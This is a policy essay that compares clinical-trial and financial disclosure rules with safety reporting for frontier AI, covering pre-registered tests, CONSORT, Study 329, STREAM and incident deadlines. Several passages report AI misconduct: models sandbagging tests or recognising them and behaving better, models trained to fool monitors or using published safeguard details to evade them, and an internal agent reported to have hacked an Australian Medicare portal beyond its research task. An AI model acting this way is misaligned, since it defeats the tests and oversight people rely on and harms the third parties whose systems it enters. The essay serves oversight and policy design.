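The case for PREP-Eval still rests mostly on experience in other fields. Carro and colleagues tried it on five existing studies and one hypothetical case, which shows that it can describe an evaluation but not that it makes reports more honest. They also acknowledge that it may not cover everything a large developer does for a frontier model, and that it is poorly suited to very short timelines, which are common for tests shortly before a release.

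A developer can follow its plan exactly and still be wrong because the plan rests on a bad assumption. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want the law to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing them. For a test of an existing model, the main ones are:

- The developer has thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task couldn't carry out the dangerous task either.
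- The testers have got the model to perform as well as it can.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because testers can try what a criminal would try. They don't see how developers could do so for a model acting on its own, which might deliberately do badly on the test or find a route to harm that no human had considered. Tests meant to warn about future models depend on more assumptions, for example that early signs of a dangerous ability will appear well before the ability itself.

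They would stop development if a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. They believe nobody can currently justify many of them, so this could halt work on the most capable models. A lawmaker who thinks that goes too far could still require a list of the assumptions. If developers had to file the list with the test plan, they couldn't wait until after a worrying score to decide that the test had been unrealistic.

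### An example entry

The table shows what a developer might register for a hacking test like the one described earlier, with 100 tasks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date filed | 2 March, before anyone runs the test on this model |
| Hypothesis | The model can't break into typical company networks without human help |
| Model version | A-5, build of 1 March, with its refusals trained away; any later build needs a new test |
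| Test | Intrusion tasks, version 2.1, all 100 tasks |
| Primary result | Share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries |
| Effort to draw out ability | Two engineers spend three weeks improving prompts and tools on separate practice tasks |
| Cheating | Counts as failure; the developer also reports the score with cheating counted as success |
| Stopping rule | Stop after ten tries at every task, whatever the score; repeat a try only if the equipment fails, and log it |
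| Threshold | 50% |
| Effect on release | 40 or fewer tasks solved: release with ordinary safeguards. 41 or more: no release until the stricter safeguards are in place |
| Main assumption | The tasks are no harder than attacks on real companies |

The cut-off is 40 tasks, not 49, to allow for chance variation in the score. If the model solves 40 of the 100 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to just under 50%, so the developer can reasonably conclude that the model is below the threshold. At 41, the interval extends past 50%, and the developer must act as if the model had reached the threshold, as the entry specified in advance.

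The model version matters because a developer may have dozens of slightly different builds. A model whose true ability is exactly 50% has about a 3% chance of passing by solving 40 or fewer of 100 tasks. If the developer tested 20 equally capable builds, each on a fresh set of similar tasks, there is about a 44% chance that at least one would pass, and the developer could report only that one. If developers had to register the version for each test and report a result for every entry, the other 19 tests would also be on record.

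The fields on effort and stopping address the risk that an AI developer will stop looking for dangerous results too early. A developer that wants to release its model hopes for a weak result, whereas a drug company hopes for a strong one and may be tempted to keep looking until it finds it. If the developer's engineers gave up on better prompts after an afternoon, the score would be low but would be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

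### Novices in a biology laboratory

A recent trial shows why it matters to choose the primary outcome in advance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. They had registered their plan beforehand, and the primary outcome was whether a participant completed the whole sequence of core tasks.

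The AI group did no better on this outcome. In that group, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. But the AI group succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

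A developer could quote the completion rates as proof that its model is harmless, and a critic could quote the 1.4 estimate as proof that it is dangerous. Both figures are accurate, but Hong and colleagues chose the primary outcome before seeing any data, so readers know that the completion rates answer the question the trial was designed for. The later estimate carries less weight and is a reason to run another trial.

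The main result is still weak evidence of safety, because the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers this small, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from a fall of more than three quarters to almost a tripling.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for trials of this kind. Researchers would decide in advance on the smallest effect that would worry them, recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it, and claim that a model is safe only if the results rule out an effect of that size. The paper's example of such an effect is a fivefold increase. By the rough calculation above, the trial by Hong and colleagues would rule out a fivefold increase in the completion rate but not a doubling. The choice between those limits determines whether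 the trial is reassuring, so somebody has to make it before the results come in.

### Surprises and secrets

One objection to registration is that nobody can plan a test properly for a model that nobody has used. Testers may discover on the first day that it can do something they hadn't considered. Carro and colleagues reply that testers can still change a registered plan or add tests, and that the plan only shows which decisions they made beforehand.

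A rule for safety tests should also treat worrying and reassuring results from unplanned tests differently. If testers find a dangerous ability outside the plan, the developer should have to act on it, just as doctors act on an unexpected side effect. But if the planned test gives a worrying score and an unplanned one gives a better score, the unplanned test should not be enough to justify release.

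Registration would also need to be quick, since developers release major models every few months. Most of the entry could stay the same from one model to the next, so the developer would mainly have to update the version and the dates. Trials with people are harder to fit between releases. Developers had replaced the models that Hong and colleagues tested by the time the results were published.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Drug companies also complained that registration would reveal their plans to competitors, and the ICMJE answered that greater public confidence would make up for it. Public confidence wouldn't make up for publishing a plan that describes which steps towards a biological weapon a model might help with. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a blog post, adds that leaving such work out could be risky too, because the gaps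 in a register might point a novice towards it. The post concludes that a register for AI safety research probably isn't worthwhile, partly because it would need many researchers to take part. A law that applied to a few large developers wouldn't depend on volunteers, but it would still have to keep dangerous details secret.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute keep a register that only approved people can read, and review each plan before the test begins. A developer that doesn't want to share its plan even with them could file a sealed entry. It would use a standard program to convert the document into a short string of characters, called a hash, and publish only the hash and the date. When the developer later showed the plan to a regulator, the regulator would run the same program and compare the hashes, which would differ if anyone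 had made even a small change to the document.

A hash proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but a dishonest developer could still cheat in two ways. It could seal several plans with different thresholds and later open only the one that suited its results. To prevent this, the register should number every entry and require the developer to open all its entries to the regulator by a fixed date. The developer could also run the test first and write the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues note that this becomes harder if reviewers can demand changes to the plan before the test, which means reviewers must be able to read it. If the plan is too sensitive even for reviewers, an auditor could compare the filing date with computer logs of when the developer first ran the test.

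## Clinical trial reporting standards and access to full results

Registering a clinical trial helps only if somebody later compares the plan with the published results. Medical journals have tried to make this comparison easier with a checklist for authors, but some misleading articles were exposed only after outsiders obtained the full data.

### The CONSORT checklist

Researchers and journal editors first published the CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) checklist in 1996 for trials that assign patients to treatments at random. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, which has 30 items. Authors must report the trial's registration number, which outcomes they planned to measure and when, how they chose the number of patients, and the harms in each group. They must also include a diagram showing how many people joined each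 group, how many dropped out and how many were included in the analysis.

One item concerns allocation concealment, which means that nobody enrolling patients can find out which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who knew could steer the sickest patients away from a new drug and make it look better than it is. Readers can't rule this out unless the paper explains how the trial prevented it.

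For the 2025 revision of CONSORT, 317 people, mostly statisticians and other researchers, rated the proposed changes, and 30 experts then met to discuss them. The new items cover access to the trial's data, the authors' financial conflicts and how the researchers looked for harms. Authors must also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes they hadn't planned to measure. CONSORT covers only reporting, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item if its authors describe it honestly.

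### Endorsing and enforcing

Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 studies of 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than others on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. Their articles were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately. None of the 50 studies was a randomised experiment, so the differences may exist because careful journals were more likely to endorse the checklist. Three members of the review team also lead the CONSORT group.

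In 2008, CONSORT published a short list of items to include in abstracts, which many doctors read instead of the full article. Its publication provides better evidence because journals responded to it differently. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* enforced the list by emailing authors to ask for changes or by editing the abstracts themselves. The *BMJ* only mentioned it in its instructions to authors, and two other leading journals did not mention it at all.

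*Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) examined 955 abstracts from five journals. The study checked each abstract for nine items that most abstracts had previously left out, such as harms and funding. At the two journals that enforced the guidelines, the average number of these items reported per abstract rose immediately by 1.5, and by the end of 2009 it was 53% higher than expected from the earlier trend. The other three journals showed no significant change.

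Making a checklist easier to use may not be enough either. In a randomised trial, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave some authors writing templates with the checklist items built in. They found no reliable evidence that the templates made articles more complete (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*).

### Letters to the editors

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading journals, all listed as CONSORT endorsers, made authors report the outcomes they had planned. For every trial the journals published during six weeks in late 2015, the researchers used a published protocol or a register to find the outcomes fixed before the trial began, then searched the article for them. They accepted any change the authors had declared, since there can be good reasons for one. Checking each trial took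 one to seven hours.

In 58 of the 67 trials, the article had undisclosed departures from the plan. Some were minor, but 13 articles left out a planned primary outcome. On average, an article also added more than five undisclosed new outcomes. The researchers sent the journal a correction letter about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
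| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Many editors defended the articles. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the article with the plan for themselves. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although both had printed many unplanned ones. *JAMA* said the people who run the registers should deal with inaccurate entries. Editors at *Annals* wrote that fixing outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", and that none of the discrepancies in the articles they had audited should change how readers interpret the results. They may be right about those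 articles, since Goldacre and colleagues didn't measure how often switching outcomes altered a trial's conclusion.

*Annals* and *The Lancet* had both enforced the list for abstracts, and their abstracts improved because editors checked them. Nobody reliably compared the reported outcomes with the plan, so the endorsement had little effect on how articles reported outcomes. All 5 of the *Annals* trials and 20 of the 24 in *The Lancet* needed a letter.

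### Study 329

A reader who spots a switched outcome usually can't correct it without the missing data. In 2001 a psychiatric journal published Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) in 275 depressed teenagers, which described the drug as "generally well tolerated and effective". New York's lawsuit against GlaxoSmithKline was based partly on this trial.

Fourteen years later, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's data. On the main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with Paxil and 9.1 with a placebo, a gap that chance could easily explain. Paxil did no better than the placebo on any outcome in the original plan. The 2001 article had based its positive conclusion on other outcomes.

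The new analysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among the teenagers on Paxil. Labels such as "mood lability" had hidden part of this. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the researchers read the original forms for 34% of the patients and found events under such labels that they judged to be suicidality. Two of the researchers had worked for people suing drug companies over antidepressants, which could have affected these judgements. But the team published its data tables and code, so others can check the work.

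The journal did not attach a warning to the misleading article until September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued for its retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Thirteen years earlier, GlaxoSmithKline had paid $3 billion to settle charges that covered several drugs and included an allegation that it had helped to prepare the article. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer had no standing to bring it. The journal had still not finished its own review.

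### Tamiflu

Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling the flu drug Tamiflu, partly because they expected it to keep people out of hospital. A 2003 article had pooled ten trials by the drug's maker, Roche, and reported fewer complications and hospital admissions. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that journals had published only two of the ten trials. Cochrane, a network of researchers that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the article and asked Roche for the other eight trials. Roche handed over full reports in 2013, after a public campaign by the *BMJ*.

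Tom Jefferson and colleagues (2014) used these reports to write a new review. They found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused nausea and vomiting. They found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. In 2015 another team, funded indirectly by Roche, analysed data on individual patients and found fewer admissions among people with confirmed flu. A larger review in 2023 again found no reduction. Access to the data let both sides argue about the same trials, although it didn't bring them to agreement.

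### Three layers of access

The documents that Roche released were clinical study reports, which companies write for drug regulators. A clinical study report contains the trial's protocol, the plan for analysing the data, tables of every outcome and descriptions of serious harms. It can be thousands of pages long. In the report on Study 329, the protocol begins on page 531, while the journal article was 11 pages long. Beate Wieseler and colleagues (2013) compared clinical study reports with journal articles and registers for about 100 trials. The study reports gave complete information on 86% of the outcomes that matter to patients, compared with 39% for journal articles and registers combined.

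Information about a trial now reaches people in three layers, and a developer could divide its safety information similarly:

| Reader | Clinical trial | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Journal article and results in a register | Safety report without dangerous details |
| The regulator | Clinical study report, often with data on each patient | Full report, test questions, logs and methods |
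| Approved researchers | Data on each patient, usually on a secure system | Selected logs and questions, in a secure room |

Researchers who want to use patient data normally submit a plan for approval, then work on a system from which they can't download the data. GlaxoSmithKline took just over five weeks to approve the plan for the reanalysis of Study 329. The European Medicines Agency has published study reports on new drugs since 2016, with patients' identities and some trade secrets removed, though it suspended most of this work for several years.

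Researchers' access to full trial results matters because a regulator may know much more than doctors do, as with the Paxil trials in children. AI law doesn't yet give researchers similar access, and California doesn't even require developers to send a regulator their unredacted reports.

AI safety reports are harder to redact than clinical trial reports. Removing a patient's name from a trial report rarely affects the conclusion, but when a report covers a test of whether a model can help build biological weapons, the most dangerous details may be the ones a reader needs to judge the test. An outside expert could read the full version and state publicly whether the redacted one gives a fair account.

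### Stopping a trial and reporting harm

Drug companies also have to watch for harm while a trial is running. In most large trials, neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the new drug, because that knowledge could bias the results. But an independent data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and a statistician, sees each group's results as they come in. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm, or is working so well that withholding it from the other group would be wrong.

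A committee that checks a trial's results while the trial is still running needs strict rules for stopping it, because repeated checks make false positives more likely. If two treatments were equally effective, and the committee checked the data five times and accepted any difference with a 5% or lower chance of arising by luck, it would wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. The committee therefore requires stronger evidence to stop a trial early. CONSORT requires authors to explain these rules and, if a trial ended early, to say why.

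In December 2006 the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 people told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million. Two days earlier its chief executive had praised torcetrapib to investors. He could do so sincerely because the committee had kept the interim results from the company.

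Individual cases also have reporting deadlines. In an American trial, a doctor must immediately tell the company about any serious adverse event, such as one in which the patient dies, is in danger of dying or has to go into hospital. If the event was unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the company must tell the FDA within 15 days, or within 7 if it was fatal or life-threatening. Because the company collects reports from every hospital in the trial, it can notice a pattern that no single doctor would see.

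Side effect reporting works less well once a drug is on sale, because most doctors then report voluntarily. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Released AI models have a similar problem, because a reporting deadline for developers helps little if the customer who saw the incident never tells them. A law could require business customers to pass on serious incidents within a few days, as doctors in a trial must.

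### STREAM and three model reports

AI developers already have a checklist similar to CONSORT. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under these criteria, a developer should explain which danger the test relates to, how it graded the answers, which version of the model it tested and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. It should also give the margin of error, compare the model with human experts, and say what result would have changed its conclusion.

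In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each test separately. On their best-described tests, the reports at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

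For seven of the 23 criteria, no report complied even partly. None included a sample question, full details of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what evidence would have led to a different verdict. But each of the other 16 criteria was fully or partly met by at least one report, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another.

Some omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and came close on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required choosing one correct answer, but this version may have been too easy to show o3's progress. When the test's maker later used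 a harder version that required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes judgement. They sent their scores to the companies and considered any objections. The reports predate the standard, so the scores show what developers disclosed without a checklist, not whether they would follow one. Reed and colleagues also thought that model reports were becoming more detailed over time.

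STREAM sensibly lets developers get credit for a detail they leave out for security reasons if an independent third party has seen it and vouches for it. Reed and colleagues also suggest publishing a sample question with the name of the pathogen removed.

STREAM needs someone to enforce it, as the editors at *Annals* and *The Lancet* did with the standard for abstracts. A regulator could check each safety report for missing items and send incomplete ones back, which would take hours rather than months. If the law treated an incomplete report as no report, a developer that released a model with an incomplete report would face the penalty for releasing it without any. The regulator should also compare the results with the registered test plan, since a developer could fill in every item and still report different outcomes from the ones it registered.

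### A committee that sees the results first

Before releasing a model, a developer could give a monitoring committee the results of dangerous-capability tests. In the hacking test registered earlier, for example, the testers would send the logs to the committee and the developer at the same time. The committee would check that the testers had followed the plan and advise the developer on release. It could then monitor incidents during a limited release and advise the developer to stop the release if the model did worse than expected.

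If an AI developer's own staff ran the tests, an outside committee couldn't keep the results from the company the way Pfizer's committee did. Its members would also need the same protection from the developer as any outside auditor. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay releases, but directors have duties to the company that members of an outside committee would not have.

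A monitoring committee in medicine can usually only make recommendations, but a company that ignored them would have trouble getting the drug approved. Companies also write clinical study reports because they can't sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the evidence. The American AI laws don't let any authority reject a model because its test results are bad. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't approve models in advance.

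A checklist and incident deadlines can work without the power to withhold approval, since an authority can fine a developer for an incomplete or late report. Lawmakers can require a full file too, but a developer facing only a modest fine may send as little as it can, whereas a drug company that does so delays its own product. The committee depends most on the power to withhold approval. Without it, lawmakers could still require a developer to publish the committee's advice before release, along with its reasons if it decides to release against that advice.

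## Where the comparisons with frontier AI break down

Disclosure in finance and medicine has worked best when a gatekeeper required the report before granting the organisation access, people agreed on what the report should measure, and serious errors were usually discovered within a few years. Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. It also raises problems that company accounts and drug trials don't, though most of these have at least a partial solution.

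### Gatekeepers, measures and errors

A company that stops filing accounts can lose its stock exchange listing. Leading medical journals won't publish an unregistered trial, and a drug company that doesn't give the FDA its trial results can't sell the drug. These gatekeepers use the disclosures themselves, so they notice when one is missing. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) had no such gatekeeper, and few companies followed its template in full.

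AI reports have no proper gatekeeper. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the allegation is correct, OpenAI had already released the models when the group made it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the California law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Cloud companies could act as gatekeepers by refusing to sell models that lack complete reports, but the largest of them own stakes in the developers.

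The second condition is agreement on what to measure. Accountants all measure revenue in dollars, even though they argue about when a sale counts as revenue. Clinical trials can count deaths, which doctors seldom dispute. AI risk has no common unit, so two honest developers can test for the same danger and produce results that nobody can compare.

Some errors in AI reports are found much sooner than others. If a developer claims that its filters block dangerous requests, users may prove it wrong within days. That is much faster than in medicine, where the reanalysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original paper. But if a developer underestimates the risk of a catastrophe, the error could go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens.

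### Rare harms to outsiders

Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and claim that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are right, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe (0.9999³⁰⁰). If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 74%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the developers had judged the risk correctly. In Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, the monitoring committee could detect the extra deaths among patients taking the drug because about 15,000 people were enrolled. No comparable trial is possible for a global catastrophe because there is only one world, and some catastrophes would leave no chance to correct the report afterwards.

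The best reply is that people can learn from near misses. Air crashes are rare, so since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about dangerous situations that ended safely. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation and clinical trials as fields where compulsory disclosure, audits and incident reports provide information that private incentives would not.

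AI had many near misses in 2026, but they are harder to interpret than those in aviation. Two aircraft that pass within 50 metres of each other have obviously almost collided, but when an AI agent reads files it shouldn't, nobody knows how close that is to a catastrophe. Near misses can still show which safeguards fail and how often.

### Reports that go out of date

A drug company can't change a pill's ingredients after approval without going back to the regulator, but AI developers change their models and safeguards all the time. An expert quoted by Scimex after one of this year's break-ins by AI agents warned that a system may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change. A safety report that was accurate on the day of release could therefore be misleading a month later.

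Company accounts go out of date too, which is why listed companies file quarterly reports and announce important events in between. California requires a new safety report for a "substantially modified" model, but under the text in AGORA, each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal models after every significant change, and at least every 90 days. They also discuss a more precise trigger, which would require a developer to update its report whenever a change invalidates its published argument that the model is safe. If little has changed, the developer could confirm the old report. Both triggers rely on developers to notice the change, so an inspector would need to compare the reports with a log of changes to the model.

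### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may recognise a safety test and behave better than usual, which a drug in a clinical trial cannot do. The car industry has had a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads and measuring the exhaust.

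Developers can similarly check how models behave in real use. OpenAI, for example, monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. However, Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Monitoring real use is also a poor way to check for the worst dangers, because nobody should wait to see whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose whether they have deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors, for instance by training it to do so. If a developer has succeeded, reassuring results from those monitors deserve much less trust.

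### Details that help attackers

Publishing a company's revenue doesn't help anyone steal from it, but a detailed account of an AI developer's filters could help someone get past them. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use published details to evade the safeguards. Financial auditors face a similar risk from dishonest managers who read their plans, but not from the thing they are auditing.

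A partial solution is to give regulators and approved researchers more information than the public, as medicine does with trial data. Charnock and colleagues also say that it is usually safe to publish how a developer trains a model to behave well, but it may not be safe to publish details of the specific monitors that catch bad behaviour. METR compares dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which researchers normally report without immediately making them public.

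Keeping test questions secret can also stop developers from training their models on them. Dave and colleagues simulated a market in which AI companies competed on test scores. Keeping the tests secret brought most scores closer to what users experienced, but moved a few further away. The simulation is too simplified to predict what real companies would do, but it is a reason not to assume that secret tests are always better.

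### Few developers and few checkers

Researchers could measure the effect of the 1964 securities law by comparing the many companies it covered with others. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so nobody will be able to measure the effect of an AI law as well. But the small number makes supervision easier, since an inspector could visit every developer each year. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine the strongest models they had in-house, in the first review of internal-use risks to cover several companies.

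The shortage of qualified checkers is more serious. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, illustrates how small the pool is. By the time the report came out in November, one of its 13 writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they also make it hard to find a checker who has no reason to favor a past or future employer.

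CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that could help. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. Neither law can produce experts, but regular paid work might attract them, as compulsory audits of company accounts attracted accountants.

### Danger before release

Car makers run crash tests before they sell a car because the main danger begins once people drive it. METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public well before its release. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developer didn't intend, possibly even during training. A safety report published on the day of release comes too late for these dangers.

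METR would treat the most capable models more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, for which safety rules apply long before anyone uses the finished product. Developers would test models before wide internal use and secure the weights before training more powerful models. Reports on internal use would then need their own timetable. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report to a section in the system card, because a card covers one release and may omit internal work unrelated to that release.

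### The break-in at Medicare

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a health statistics agency and failed. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The main dates, in Australian time, were:

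- **19 June:** The agent broke into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal was vulnerable.

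OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that the government would also examine why its own systems did not detect the breach.

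Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and at least another 29 before it told Australia. The table shows when a report would have been due if each reporting period had started on 12 August.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Report due | Would the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber filing | The company decides that the incident is material to investors | 18 August | Probably not |
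| Drug trial safety report | The company decides that the event is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the drug | 27 August | Only by analogy |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 27 August | Probably not |

OpenAI isn't listed, so it had no duty to make a cyber filing with the SEC. Even a listed developer might not have had to, because the SEC's rule concerns incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. According to National Law Review, 41 companies announced a new cyber incident on Form 8-K after April 2024, but only 15 used the compulsory item. The other 26 used an item for voluntary announcements. The rule is still useful because companies can't wait until they know everything before filing. Gerding (2024), then a senior SEC official, pointed out that a company must say what information is missing and amend the filing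 once it has that information.

The drug trial rule in eCFR's *IND safety reporting* would work better for AI if lawmakers adapted it. An event can count as serious even if nobody is hurt, as long as it could have endangered the patient and might have needed treatment to prevent serious harm. An event is unexpected unless the company had already described it with the right severity and detail, so under a similar AI rule, a vague warning that agents may exceed their instructions wouldn't exempt a developer from reporting. The company must also tell every doctor testing the drug about the event, and an AI developer might similarly have to warn other developers. Filing a report doesn't count as admitting that the drug caused the harm, which makes it easier to report early.

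SB 53 has a higher threshold for reporting. The break-in hurt nobody, so it could have been reportable only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that it did. If the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI would have reported it confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lets the state share such reports with other state bodies and the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments, so OpenAI could have fully complied without Australia learning anything.

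All three deadlines start running only when the company discovers or judges something, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. Medicine's seven-day deadline for deaths and life-threatening reactions is stricter, because it runs from when the company first receives the information, not from when it decides what the information means. AI laws could adopt this starting point and also require developers to review agents' logs within a set time. In August, before Australia knew about the break-in, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

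Somebody also has to be ready to receive the report. OpenAI's email took about 36 hours to reach the right staff and nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A named contact in each country would have saved more than a week.

Deadlines also matter because companies may prefer to say nothing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents targeted a wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, testing and use. The Medicare case supports OpenAI on this point, but a company can notify the victim of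 a break-in without an industry standard.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandatory disclosure as a general remedy. They argue that it usually fails because people don't read what they receive, don't understand it or can't use it, and that each new form leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and it can then replace rules that would work.

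Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Disclosure can even make conduct worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough. An AI developer might likewise feel freer to release a model after warning everyone about a danger it poses.

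Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly write about ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as a patient signing a consent form or a borrower choosing a mortgage. The main readers of a safety report are specialists, and one evaluator who spots a bad test can alert everyone else. American mines also became safer when their owners had to include safety records that were already public in their financial reports. So their argument that people don't read disclosures is weaker for AI, but their political argument is strong. Legislators who have passed one law on AI safety may feel less pressure to pass another, and California passed a disclosure law after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill.

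### Licences and safety duties

If readers can't protect themselves from a dangerous model, perhaps the law should control the model directly. Drug regulation offers a strong precedent. A 1906 American law prohibited false labels on medicines but didn't require testing. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

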